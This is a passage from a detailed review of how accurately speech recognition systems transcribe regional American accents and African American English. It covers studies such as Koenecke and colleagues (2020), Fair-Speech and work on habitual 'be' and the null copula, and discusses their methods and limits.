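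There are two more general reasons to doubt that the regions are equivalent. The recogniser had been trained on the same kinds of commands from speakers in the dataset, which may have removed differences that an ordinary recogniser would show. Exact match also doesn't count mistakes that leave the request unchanged, such as dropping "the" from "play the song Abbey Road".

Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, avoided both problems. They ran two systems, ZIPA and WhisperIPA, on the Sonos recordings without adapting either system to the commands. These systems transcribe individual sounds instead of words, and the researchers counted wrong sounds much as the word error rate counts wrong words.

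The study used software that converts written words into a standard pronunciation to decide which sounds were correct. If a Southerner says "rahd" for "ride" and the system transcribes that vowel accurately, it is counted as an error. This scoring should exaggerate the differences between regional accents, but they were still small. Among the American regions, Southerners had the highest error rate on both systems, but it was no more than 1.7 percentage points above that of any other region. The rate for the Latino group was 6 to 9 points higher than for any American region.

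Saha and colleagues also tried a score that forgives substitutions between similar sounds. With two systems, two scores and 15 pairs of American regions, they made 60 comparisons. Four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. All four involved Southerners, who had the highest error rates on both systems under both scores, so the recognisers may have a real but slight difficulty with Southern accents. Mid-Atlantic speakers, the hardest mainstream group for Chang and colleagues' recognisers, had the lowest or second-lowest error rate every time.

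Commercial smart speakers have shown small regional differences too. In a *Washington Post* test that Ngueajio and Washington summarise, 100 people in 20 American cities gave thousands of commands to Google Home and Amazon's Alexa. Google Home was 3% less likely to respond accurately to people with Southern accents than to people with Western ones. Alexa was 2% more likely to understand people from the East Coast than people from the Midwest.

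### Why commands and interviews disagree

Chance is the simplest explanation. The interviews had few speakers per region, and the Mid-Atlantic, their hardest mainstream region, was not the hardest in the larger Sonos dataset. But there are also good reasons to expect accents to matter more in conversation.

One reason accent differences look small in voice commands is that recognisers make so few errors on them. In the interviews, the Mid-Atlantic error rate was about 25% higher than the Midland rate. If the same relative difference applied to the commands, with an average error rate of 2.5%, it would come to only about 0.6 percentage points, or six extra errors per thousand words. The recogniser could therefore have just as much relative difficulty with an accent in both settings, but someone asking for a song would hardly notice it, while someone relying on a transcript of an hour-long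 meeting would probably notice seven extra errors per hundred words.

Commands are also more predictable. The Sonos recordings last about three and a half seconds on average, and those that control playback, such as "play louder", use only 926 different wordings. Sekkat and colleagues divided the data by speaker, not by wording, so the training data probably included many of the test commands. Their recogniser could therefore predict a word from the rest of the command even when the speaker's vowel was unfamiliar. Song and artist names are harder to predict. The recogniser handled 99% of the control commands correctly, but only 76% of the requests for particular music.

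Clopper and Pisoni report that reading from a script can weaken an accent. A script also removes regional grammar and vocabulary. Sekkat and colleagues give the Southern "I done had enough" as an example of grammar that causes little trouble for a music player, since people rarely need it to ask for a song.

The Sonos region labels are also rough. Participants chose their own region, mainly by geography, and nobody checked their accents by listening. A Southerner who avoided a Southern accent, as Stephen Colbert did, would still count as Southern. If many participants did so, the group's average would understate how poorly the recogniser handles a strong Southern accent. Sekkat and colleagues also found that the system performed much worse for some individuals than for others in the same group, and they suggest hesitations and slow speech as possible causes.

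The Nationwide Speech Project could help separate these explanations, because it has both read and conversational speech from the same 60 people. If a researcher ran one current recogniser on both and the regional differences appeared only in conversation, speaking style would be a likely cause. Ten people per region would still be too few to measure the differences precisely.

For short commands, the evidence suggests that researchers can combine most mainstream American regions without much effect on the result. They have less reason to do so for interviews, meetings or phone calls, where regions could still differ by several points.

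### Southern and Appalachian speech

Southern accents are the most likely exception. Few linguists would call a strong Southern accent General American, but studies of "mainstream" or white American speakers often include Southerners, as the Nationwide Speech Project does. Few recent tests measure how recognisers handle Southern or Appalachian speech, and most of those use specialised tools or old recordings.

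*The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022) used DARLA, a Dartmouth system that transcribes speech automatically for linguists, to compare Southern and Midland speakers from Appalachia. DARLA got 59.5% of words wrong for the Southerners and 47.2% for the Midlanders. Two measures of speech rhythm did not reliably predict the errors. Speakers whose vowels were more spread out tended to get better transcripts, particularly in the Midland group, perhaps because their vowels were easier to tell apart.

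*Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) examined recognition errors in more detail, using recordings of people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading from "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a text that phoneticians often use. DARLA misrecognised more of the Tennesseans' vowels than the Pennsylvanians'. The researchers attributed 50.2% of the errors in the Tennessee recordings to the Southern Vowel Shift, a set of linked changes that includes pronouncing "ride" as "rahd".

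The researchers traced errors to particular vowels, which is stronger evidence that accent was responsible than a difference between two averages. The result also limits how much reading aloud can explain, because DARLA had more trouble with the Tennesseans even though they were reading. But DARLA gets nearly half of Midlanders' words wrong, so its results are a poor guide to how well a current commercial product handles Southerners.

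Whisper, a much stronger recogniser, also improves when developers train it on Southern speech. In *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, Coats trained six versions of it on interviews from a 344-hour collection recorded across the South between 1969 and 1983. On interviews kept out of training, the word error rate fell by an average of 37% in relative terms. But the training would also have adapted Whisper to old tapes and the transcribers' habits, so without a similar experiment on old recordings from another region, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the accent. Coats (2026) notes in slides on the work that few people have adapted Whisper to particular dialects of English.

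Differences between mainstream accents may also matter outside the South. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) linked recognition errors in the Pacific Northwest to pronouncing "cot" and "caught" differently, as most people around the Great Lakes do. But the study compared ethnic groups within one region, so it doesn't show that the same systems would do worse on white speakers from Chicago than on white speakers from Seattle.

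If recognisers do have trouble with Southern accents, the choice of baseline matters most for AAE speakers in the South. Koenecke and colleagues compared CORAAL speakers, including those from Princeville, North Carolina, with white Californians. A gap between the Princeville speakers and the Californians could partly reflect a Southern accent that Princeville's residents share with their white neighbours. White speakers from rural North Carolina would be a better baseline for isolating the effect of AAE.

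Chang and colleagues' error rates for the six regions ranged from 27.5% in the Midland to 34.5% in the Mid-Atlantic, so the rate for their Southern speakers must lie between those two. With white Southerners as the baseline, the gap for Princeville would therefore be between 11.8 and 18.8 points.

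## How large the gap is for African American speakers

Researchers usually start from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), which tested five commercial systems. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Later tests have nearly always found a gap in the same direction. Its size is harder to determine because the white speakers in the 2020 study were all Californians, interviewers had recorded some of the Black speakers on cassette, and transcribers don't all write African American English in the same way.

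### Five companies' systems

The five systems came from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. For Black speech, Koenecke and colleagues used CORAAL interviews with 39 people in Washington, 21 in Princeville and 13 in Rochester. For white speech, they used a similar collection, Voices of California, taking interviews with 25 people from Humboldt County, a rural area in the north of the state, and 17 from Sacramento.

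The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee was talking. Then they matched snippets from the two collections by length and by the speaker's age and gender. That left 2,141 snippets from each collection, or 19.8 hours of audio in total.

Before scoring, the researchers deleted "um" and "uh", changed "gonna" to "going to", and respelled "aks" as "ask", because no recogniser outputs "aks", however the speaker pronounces the word.

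Every system did much worse on the Black speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%, perhaps because it transcribed the audio as it arrived instead of waiting for the whole snippet. Microsoft's error rate for Black speakers was slightly higher than Apple's for white speakers.

The averages understate how often the transcripts failed altogether. Koenecke and colleagues assumed that transcripts with error rates above 50% are unusable, which ruled out 23% of the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of the white speakers'. The threshold is arbitrary, and a bad transcript can still convey the gist. Li and colleagues later used software to compare the meaning of Whisper's output on CORAAL with that of the reference transcripts. Of 766 utterances with error rates above 80%, the software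 rated about a third as at least moderately similar. But Koenecke and colleagues applied the same threshold to both groups, so its arbitrariness doesn't explain a fourteenfold difference.

Chance doesn't explain the gap either. The paper reports standard errors of around half a percentage point, apparently calculated as if every snippet were independent, although all of them came from only 115 people. On a more cautious calculation, if speakers' error rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between groups of 73 and 42 people would have a standard error of about 3 points. The measured gap of 16 points is more than five times that.

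### Rochester and dialect density

Transcription accuracy varied widely among the Black speakers, which the overall average does not show. Transcripts for Black speakers in Rochester were almost as accurate as those for white speakers in Sacramento.

| Place | Speakers | Recording | AAE features per 100 words | Median error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | cassette, 2004 | 19 | 38% |
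| Washington | 39 Black | digital, 2016 | 8.8 | 31% |
| Rochester | 13 Black | digital, 2016 | 4.7 | 20% |
| Sacramento | 17 white | digital, 2014 | not counted | 18% |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | digital, 2017 | not counted | 15% |

Koenecke and colleagues think dialect explains at least part of this pattern. A linguist familiar with AAE listened to 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites and noted every pronunciation and grammatical form typical of the dialect. One speaker from Princeville said "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist counted five features: a missing final consonant in "at", a different first consonant in "that", a weakened "r" in "Enterprise", "name" without a plural "s", and "done" for a completed action. Five features in 13 words is a dialect density of 0.38 features per word, twice the Princeville average.

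The three sites rank in the same order for dialect density as for error rate, and snippets with more features of African American English tended to have more errors. This is the study's best evidence that the recognisers performed worse because of dialect rather than because of Black speakers' voices as such. If the voices themselves were the cause, Rochester's error rate should have been much closer to Washington's.

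The systems made more errors for men than for women in both racial groups. They got 41% of words wrong for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The Black men also used more features of African American English, 13 per 100 words compared with 9.6 for the Black women.

The Rochester sample of 13 people is too small, though, to show how recognisers perform on Black speakers in western New York generally. Chang and colleagues' weaker recognisers did noticeably worse on the Rochester speakers than on white speakers from any of their six regions. Perhaps only good recognisers can handle occasional AAE features, but the two studies also used different white speakers.

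### Identical phrases

Koenecke and colleagues first looked at vocabulary as a possible cause of the errors. They estimated each recogniser's vocabulary by listing every word that appeared at least once in its transcripts. For both groups, 98% to 99% of the spoken words were on the list.

They then examined word order and grammar. The companies don't publish the language models inside their products, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins, including GPT-2. These models predict each word from the words before it. Their score, called perplexity, is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 45 on the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 on the white speakers', and the other two models also did better on the Black speakers' transcripts. One reason may be that the Black speakers used fewer distinct words, 5,651 compared with 6,280.

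The models were worse at predicting phrases with AAE grammar. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", which one speaker said, and 67 for "he's a pastor". But the linguist found only one AAE grammatical feature in every two snippets on average, compared with seven AAE pronunciations, so grammar alone is very unlikely to have doubled the error rate.

For the most direct test, the researchers found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both happened to say.

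| System | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

Averaged over the five systems, the error rates were about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Short, common phrases are easy to recognise, so both rates were lower than for the full snippets, and the absolute gap shrank from 16 points to 10. The Black speakers' error rate was still about twice that of the white speakers, except on Google's system, where it was about one and a half times as high.

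Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the recognisers handled the pronunciation and rhythm of AAE poorly, probably because the companies had trained them on too little Black speech. The matched phrases rule out vocabulary and grammar as the main cause, but not recording quality, because they came from the same two sets of recordings as everything else. A worse recording of "and my mother was a" would also produce more errors.

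### Princeville's cassettes

Princeville has the highest dialect density and error rate in the study, and it is the only place where interviewers used cassettes. Koenecke and colleagues mentioned the cassettes as a limitation but thought them unlikely to affect the main results.

Li and colleagues tested this with Whisper large-v2 and a later release of CORAAL, which added interviews from Atlanta, Valdosta in southern Georgia, and the Lower East Side of Manhattan. For better recordings of Princeville speakers, they used the documentary *This Side of the River*, whose makers interviewed residents much as the CORAAL team did, but with professional equipment.

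On short clips, Whisper got 56% of words wrong on the Princeville tapes and 29% on 316 utterances from the film. Its error rates for the two Georgia sites were between 25% and 27%. So with good sound, Whisper did only slightly worse on speakers from Princeville than on speakers from Atlanta.

The 27-point difference can't be attributed to the cassettes alone, because the film and the tapes recorded different people. The film's editor also chose which speech to include, and presumably preferred clear passages. People may also use fewer AAE features in front of a camera, but nobody measured the film's dialect density.

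Li and colleagues also found signs that Princeville's language is unusual. They trained a small language model on each site's transcripts and tested how well it predicted the other sites' transcripts, one letter at a time. The Princeville transcripts were generally the hardest to predict. Transcripts contain no recording noise, so the difference must come from what people said or how the transcribers wrote it down.

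Tape also raised error rates less elsewhere. CORAAL has an older set of Washington interviews recorded on tape and a newer set recorded digitally. When Li and colleagues ran Whisper on whole interviews, including the interviewer's questions, it got 22% of words wrong on the older set and 20% on the newer one. The rate was 27% for the Lower East Side, where the recording was digital but the interviewee had no separate microphone. Rochester had the lowest rate, 14%, and Princeville the highest, 33%. (One sentence in the paper lists these rates in an order that doesn't match the sites, but the next sentence makes the correct order clear.) On short clips, however, the older Washington tapes stood out as harder, along with Princeville and the Lower East Side.

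Leaving Princeville out of the 2020 study's results gives a rough check on how much the cassettes could matter. With every site included, weighting each site's median by its number of speakers gives an error rate of about 31% for Black speakers and 16% for white speakers, a gap of 15 points. Without Princeville, the rate for Black speakers is about 28% and the gap is 12 points. Leaving Princeville out also removes its strong dialect, so the cassettes probably account for less than the 3-point difference.

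Other differences in recording could still contribute to the remaining 12 points. CORAAL and Voices of California are separate projects, and Chang and colleagues found that CORAAL's audio was worse than their white comparison group's. But the Rochester recordings are evidence against a large effect in the 2020 study. They come from the same project and year as Koenecke and colleagues' Washington recordings, and the commercial systems transcribed them nearly as well as the Californian ones.

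### White speakers from California

The 12-point gap is also a gap between speakers from the East Coast and speakers from California. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged this but gave two reasons to think that region was not the main cause. Dialect density was linked to errors, and error rates were similar in Sacramento, a state capital, and Humboldt County, which is rural.

The second reason is weak. A resemblance between two places in California is not evidence about white speakers in North Carolina or upstate New York. In Chang and colleagues' test, comparing against white speakers from a different region changed the gap by as much as 7 points. A 7-point drop would remove more than half of a 12-point gap, though the effect of region would probably be smaller for the more accurate commercial systems.

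The first reason is better because it compares Black speakers with one another and doesn't depend on the Californians. It depends partly on Princeville, though, whose snippets combine high dialect density with poor sound. Washington and Rochester are a cleaner comparison because both sets of recordings are digital and from 2016, and the same project transcribed them. Washington's speakers used nearly twice as many AAE features as Rochester's, and their median error rate was 11 points higher.

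### Four groups from Washington State

Comparing Black and white speakers from the same region, recorded for the same collection, would avoid most of these problems. The Pacific Northwest English corpus makes that possible on a small scale. Linguists at the University of Washington recorded 112 native English speakers from five ethnic groups, all long-term residents of the region, using the same tasks and consistent equipment. But 68 of the speakers are white and only 5 are African American.

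In *Uneven success*, Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022) used the corpus to test CLOx, a transcription tool for linguists that relies on Microsoft's speech service. The four groups were white, African American, Mexican American and Yakama, a Native American people from the south of the state. Speakers talked freely, played word games and read one of Aesop's fables aloud. Coders then classified each transcription error by hand, for example as a confusion between the vowels of "pin" and "pen".

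Wassink (2021), in *Uneven success*, a talk about the same project, gave these results for 16 speakers:

| Group | Speakers | Phonetic errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 1.6 |
| African American | 3 | 3.6 |
| Yakama | 6 | 6.3 |
| Mexican American | 3 | 6.6 |

This measure is meant to capture mistakes involving particular sounds and is not a word error rate, so the 3.6 isn't comparable to Koenecke and colleagues' 35%. The ratio between the groups is easier to compare. The African American speakers had a little over twice the error rate of the white speakers, much as in 2020, even though all the speakers here came from the same state.

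With only three African American speakers, that agreement could easily be luck. Wassink listed significant differences between the white speakers and the Yakama and Mexican American speakers, but none involving the African American speakers. Two extra errors per 100 words among three people is weak evidence that a gap exists, and even weaker evidence of its size. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, a later test on the corpus's word lists, found average word error rates of 20% for four African American speakers and 15% for four white speakers.

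CLOx performed worse for at least one of the other two groups than for African Americans. A study that compares only Black and white speakers can't show this, and gives the impression that the problem is confined to AAE.

### Four people's transcripts of the same speech

A recogniser's error rate also depends on who wrote the reference transcript. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters for AAE, using four human transcripts of about ten hours of CORAAL interviews. One was CORAAL's own, which linguists familiar with AAE had written and checked in several stages. Two came from the transcription company Rev, one ordered with no information about the speakers and the other with an "African American" tag. The fourth came from a competitor, Amberscript.

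Heuser and colleagues then scored the human transcripts against each other, treating one of each pair as a recogniser's output, and found word error rates between 10% and 20%. The two Rev transcripts were the most alike, and the CORAAL and Amberscript transcripts differed most. For comparison, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 15% on white Californians in 2020. Professional transcripts of AAE interviews can therefore differ from each other as much as a commercial recogniser's output differed from the reference transcripts of white speech.

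Much of the disagreement was about how to transcribe the speech, not what the speaker had said. The largest category that Heuser and colleagues identified was how much hesitation to keep, such as "um", repeated words and false starts. Li and colleagues give the example "on the on the rise". If the reference transcript keeps the repetition and the recogniser writes "on the rise", it has made two deletions in five words, an error rate of 40%. (They give the rate as 67%, which would be right if the shorter text were the reference.) Whisper tends to leave hesitations out, so its error rate is higher when the reference transcript keeps them.

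AAE grammar was the second-largest category. In its style guide, Rev tells transcribers to follow "English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", so they must decide whether to add "is" to "she happy". Rev trains its recogniser on its transcribers' work, so the recogniser can learn to make the same choices. Its output was closer to Rev's human transcripts than to most of the others.

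When Heuser and colleagues scored the two recognisers against different human transcripts, the error rate could change by 5%, which seems to mean percentage points. If the choice of transcript had added 5 points to the Black speakers' error rate in 2020 and nothing to the white speakers', the real gap would have been 11 points, not 16.

The effect on the 2020 gap was probably smaller than that. Koenecke and colleagues had already deleted filler words and standardised the most common reduced forms. Transcribers also have to decide how to handle white speakers' repetitions and false starts, and those choices would raise the error rate for both groups. Heuser and colleagues had no white interviews, so they couldn't measure how much of the disagreement is specific to AAE. The matched phrases had identical reference transcripts for both groups, yet the error rate was still twice as high for Black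 speakers. Transcription style makes any single error rate on AAE uncertain by several points, but it can't be the main reason for the gap.

### Newer systems

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020, and companies update their products continually, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2020 comparison with the current commercial versions and published the results. Cunningham and colleagues searched for research on fairness in speech recognition for AAE and similar varieties and found only 44 papers that met their criteria, many of which proposed methods or principles. Metzger and colleagues tested recent recognisers but used no recordings chosen to represent AAE.

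*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It ran nine open models, which anyone can download, on Fair-Speech, the collection of smart-speaker commands. Five of the nine use a large language model trained on ordinary text to write out the words. The study tested whether such a model would widen the gap for Black speakers because it had learned mostly from standard written English.

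All nine models had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any of the other six ethnic groups. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model overall, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. That gap of 5.7 percentage points is far smaller than in 2020, but the error rate for Black speakers is now three times the rate for white speakers, up from twice. The five language models did not consistently widen the disparity. One of them, Granite-Speech-8B, had the smallest ratio between the highest and lowest group error rates of any reasonably accurate model.

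Whisper large-v3 had the smallest gap between Black and white speakers, with error rates of 10.3% and 9.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ginjala and colleagues credit the larger Whisper model with narrowing the gap. But its error rate for white speakers was higher than its overall rate of 7.8%, so white speakers were a poor baseline for this model. Qwen3 transcribed Black speakers more accurately than Whisper did, even though its gap was nearly 6 points and Whisper's was less than 1.

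These figures are only loosely comparable with the 2020 ones because Fair-Speech records ethnicity, not dialect, and short commands leave little room for AAE grammar. Participants phrased the commands themselves, so wording could differ between speakers, although Ginjala and colleagues describe the sentences as identical for everyone.

The size of the gap can also depend on chance during training. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the smaller Granite-Speech model six times on the same 460 hours of LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. The error rate for Black speakers in Fair-Speech varied by up to 4.7 points across the six runs. On the clean LibriSpeech recordings that developers use to check their work, the six versions differed by only 0.04 points, so testing on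 LibriSpeech alone would not have revealed the variation.

That range is nearly as large as Qwen3's gap between Black and white speakers. It comes from one model adapted on one narrow kind of speech, and the effect of the seed was weaker with 960 hours of more varied recordings. Still, a difference of a few points between two systems' gaps may not mean that one company has treated Black speakers better than another. But Black speakers remained the worst-served group at every model setting in the experiment.

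There is less evidence from real conversations, but it shows a gap in the same direction. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested recognisers on conversations between patients and home-visit nurses. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a later article on AI note-taking for nurses, Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and two Amazon systems all did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) found that recognition was less accurate for Black tutors than for white tutors, probably because of how their speech sounded.

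In recent results for Qwen3 and Whisper on short commands, the gap between Black and white speakers is roughly 1 to 6 percentage points. There is no comparable figure for conversation on current commercial systems. The error rates still quoted, 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, come from products from around 2019. The present gap could be much smaller in percentage points but no smaller in relative terms. Measuring it would require testing today's systems on Black and white speakers from the same places, with equally good recordings and the same transcribers.

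## Which dialect features cause errors, and whether newer systems remove them

Koenecke and colleagues' comparison of identical phrases suggested that pronunciation was the main source of errors for Black speakers. The comparison couldn't show which pronunciations the systems got wrong, or how many errors a grammatical feature such as the null copula causes when a speaker uses it. Later studies have examined features individually. Most compare CORAAL utterances with and without a feature, so their results don't depend on the choice of mainstream speakers.

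### How context helps and misleads

A recogniser weighs two things when it chooses between possible transcripts: how well the words fit the sound, and how likely people are to say those words together. Older designs do this explicitly. They look for the words that give the highest value of

P(sound | words) × P(words)

Here the acoustic model supplies P(sound | words), the probability of the recorded sound if the speaker said those words, and the language model supplies P(words), the probability that anyone would say those words in that order. Whisper does not multiply two separate terms, but it makes much the same trade-off because it predicts each piece of text from both the audio and the text it has already written.

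Reduced consonants make words harder to identify by sound alone. If a speaker pronounces "test" as "tes'", the recording matches "Tess" better than "test". A system can use context to correct this, since "test" is much more likely than "Tess" after "she passed the".

African American English (AAE) grammar causes errors through the language model. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) gives the example "I be in my office by 7:30", which means that the speaker is usually there by then. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the audio fits "I be" four times better than "I'll be", but a language model trained on mainstream text rates "I'll be in my office" as fifty times likelier than "I be in my office". The system then favors "I'll be" by about twelve to one and transcribes a statement about the speaker's routine as a plan for the future.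 If the model had been trained on enough AAE to lower its ratio to two to one, the system would have transcribed the sentence correctly.

Language models have little chance to learn African American English (AAE) from their training text. Mojarad and Tang cite an audit by Deas and colleagues, which found that AAE makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open training collections. Common quality filters also remove AAE more often than mainstream English.

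One recognition error can cause another, which Martin and Tang call a domino effect. If a system transcribes "melting" in "melting ice" as "cooking", then "rice" becomes a more likely next word than "ice". This is a concern for speech that combines AAE pronunciation with AAE grammar, because unexpected grammar could remove the context a system needs to recover "test" from "tes'".

### Habitual "be"

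Martin and Tang collected the instances of "be" in CORAAL, which then held about 105 hours of interviews, and labelled each one by hand as habitual or not. After removing the speech of interviewers who weren't Black, they had 376 habitual examples and 2,974 ordinary ones, such as "I will be going there tomorrow". They ran the clips through Google's commercial recogniser and DeepSpeech, an open system from Mozilla. They counted a "be" as correct only if the transcript preserved its grammatical role, so "I'll be" for "I be" was an error.

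| Share of "be" transcribed correctly | Ordinary "be" | Habitual "be" |
|---|---|---|
| Google, single utterance | 72% | 33% |
| Google, whole speaking turn | 77% | 29% |
| DeepSpeech, single utterance | 39% | 8% |
| DeepSpeech, whole speaking turn | 49% | 15% |

Both systems were less than half as accurate on habitual "be" as on ordinary "be", although the two sound the same. Differences in noise, speaking speed and the amount of surrounding speech did not explain this. When given the whole turn, both systems did better on ordinary "be", but Google's did slightly worse on habitual "be". The extra context may have strengthened predictions that don't fit AAE, though a four-point drop on 376 examples could be chance.

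Errors were also more common in the words around habitual "be". On single utterances, Google's system had an error rate of 55% on the words before it and 48% on the words after it, compared with 37% and 35% around ordinary "be". Other AAE features may explain some of this difference, since a speaker who uses habitual "be" may well use them in the same utterance.

Martin and Tang concluded that an error mainly affects the words after it, because many language models look only at preceding words. DeepSpeech's results fit this, but Google's don't fit it well, because errors after "be" predicted whether the system got "be" wrong slightly better than errors before it did.

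### Adding a language model

Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, studied two pronunciation features, reduced consonant clusters and "-in'" for "-ing", in CORAAL's oldest Washington interviews, which have 68 speakers. They tested a large version of wav2vec 2.0 that had been trained to transcribe using LibriSpeech. They first ran it as it normally works, spelling words letter by letter from the sound without a separate language model, and then ran it with a language model added.

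Without a language model, a reduced consonant cluster raised an utterance's error rate by about 2.6 percentage points, and "-in'" for "-ing" raised it by 4.0. With the language model, the increases were 3.1 and 3.0 points. The language model made the transcripts considerably more accurate overall but hardly changed the extra errors associated with these pronunciations.

The language model was good at removing errors in which the system writes a word that differs by one sound from what the speaker said. Short words have many such neighbours. "Tes'" has 21, including "guess" and "ten". Among the words that Mojarad and Tang tracked, these errors fell from 1,006 to 277, but they had made up only 8% of all errors on those words. The total fell less sharply, from 12,734 to 8,283. Even these figures are probably too favourable, because Mojarad and Tang built the language model from transcripts of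 Washington interviews that included the ones in the test, so its data already contained the correct answers.

In *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) examined whether a recogniser loses the reduced consonant at an early stage, before context can help. They trained a small classifier on the numbers that each layer of the two networks produced for 6,760 words from Washington and Detroit speakers. The classifier distinguished reduced clusters from full ones with high accuracy. When a speaker said only the "n" of a final "nt" or "nd", it could also often identify whether the missing consonant was a "t" or a "d".

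The networks therefore keep information about the missing consonant, which suggests that the errors come from how later stages use it. However, the classifier may sometimes have recognised "want" as a word and inferred the "t", rather than detecting a trace of the "t" itself. Mojarad and Tang gave each network the whole utterance, and although no speaker was in both the training and test groups, the same words could appear in both.

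### What a missing "is" costs

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang measured pronunciation and grammar together, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers in all eight parts of CORAAL. Of these utterances, 4,891 had a word ending in a consonant cluster but no place for "is" or "are", 2,706 had a place for "is" or "are" (whether or not the speaker said it) but no cluster, and 2,439 had both.

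They tested five systems: two versions of Kaldi (an older design with separate acoustic and language models), two sizes of wav2vec 2.0, and the smallest English version of Whisper. The last two columns below show how many percentage points each feature added to an utterance's error rate when it occurred without the other feature.

| System | Overall error rate | Missing "is" or "are" | Reduced cluster |
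|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 28.5% | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 42.1% | 13.0 | 2.9 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base | 47.9% | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| Kaldi, 2,500 hours of training | 55.3% | 13.6 | 0.3 |
| Kaldi, 250 hours of training | 56.4% | 9.7 | 0.8 |

The null copula raised the error rate substantially on every system. Reduced consonant clusters had a small effect, which was clearly different from zero only for wav2vec 2.0 large.

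Reduced consonant clusters cause errors mostly on the word that contains them. On all five systems, the odds of an exact transcription were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high for a full cluster as for a reduced one. The effect looks smaller when errors are averaged over the whole utterance. If reducing "best" in "They just told me the best idea" makes a system ten percentage points more likely to get that word wrong, the expected error rate across all seven words rises by only 1.4 points.

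The cluster effect is probably also an underestimate, because the software used to label clusters as reduced or full was not very reliable. On a sample of 2,714 words, its labels matched one human annotator's 64% of the time and another's only 41% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other just 60% of the time, so this judgement is hard for people too. If many clusters were mislabelled in both directions, the two groups would look more alike than they are.

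Much of the penalty for the null copula, a missing "is" or "are", could come from systems writing standard grammar and getting everything else right. CORAAL's transcripts keep the speaker's grammar, so an added "is" or "are" counts as an error. In an eight-word utterance, one extra "are" adds 12.5 points to the word error rate, about the size of the penalty in the table. Mojarad and Tang did not check what the systems wrote where the verb was missing. They did find that, in utterances with a missing verb, other words containing consonant clusters were less likely to be transcribed exactly, which an added verb alone would not explain.

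However, recording quality might explain the apparent effect of the grammar. In the set with both features, most of the utterances with "is" or "are" came from Washington interviews recorded digitally between 2015 and 2017. Those without either verb came from across the corpus, which includes tapes from the 1960s. The analysis did not adjust for this difference, so the true effect could be smaller.

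The study's main question was whether the two features compound. If a missing "is" adds 12 points to the error rate and a reduced cluster adds 2, having both in an utterance should add about 14 if the effects add up, and more if each makes the other worse. Allowing for such an interaction did not improve the statistical model for any of the five systems, either for whole utterances or for the words with clusters. Counting the separate analyses of sentences like "she happy" and "they walking", one of 30 tests showed compounding, but chance alone would produce one or two such results.

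This is reasonable evidence that reduced consonant clusters and the null copula do not strongly compound each other's errors, but weaker evidence that they do not compound at all. Within the margins of error, their combined effect could be up to four points larger than the sum of their separate effects, or up to eight points smaller. Reduced clusters also barely changed the utterance error rate, so the null copula had little effect to amplify. Two grammatical features, such as the null copula and habitual "be", might still compound, because both change the sequence of words.

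A missing "is" (the null copula) causes more errors per occurrence than a reduced consonant, but it occurs much less often. In Koenecke and colleagues' sample, the linguist found about one grammatical feature for every two snippets, which averaged 17 seconds each. If a snippet contained about 50 words and each grammatical feature caused one extra error, grammar would account for about one percentage point of the 16-point gap. The newer study is therefore compatible with the earlier conclusion that pronunciation mattered more overall. A developer who wants to lower the total error rate may gain more by improving recognition of common pronunciations.

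All five systems are small or old by current standards. Whisper tiny has 39 million parameters, the adjustable weights in a network, while the largest Whisper model has about 1.5 billion. Mojarad and Tang did not test recent systems that use a large language model to write the transcript. Such a system more strongly favors likely word sequences, so it might recover "test" more often but also add "is" more often.

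### "Cot" and "caught" in four commercial systems

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* looked at both vowels and consonants for the causes of errors. In 2022, it tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on 16 people from Washington State, four from each of the four ethnic groups in Wassink's earlier work. Each person read words in the frame "write ___ today". The error rate was 10 percentage points higher for Black speakers than for white speakers on Apple's and Google's systems, and 2 points higher on Amazon's. IBM's system got 21% of words wrong for both groups.

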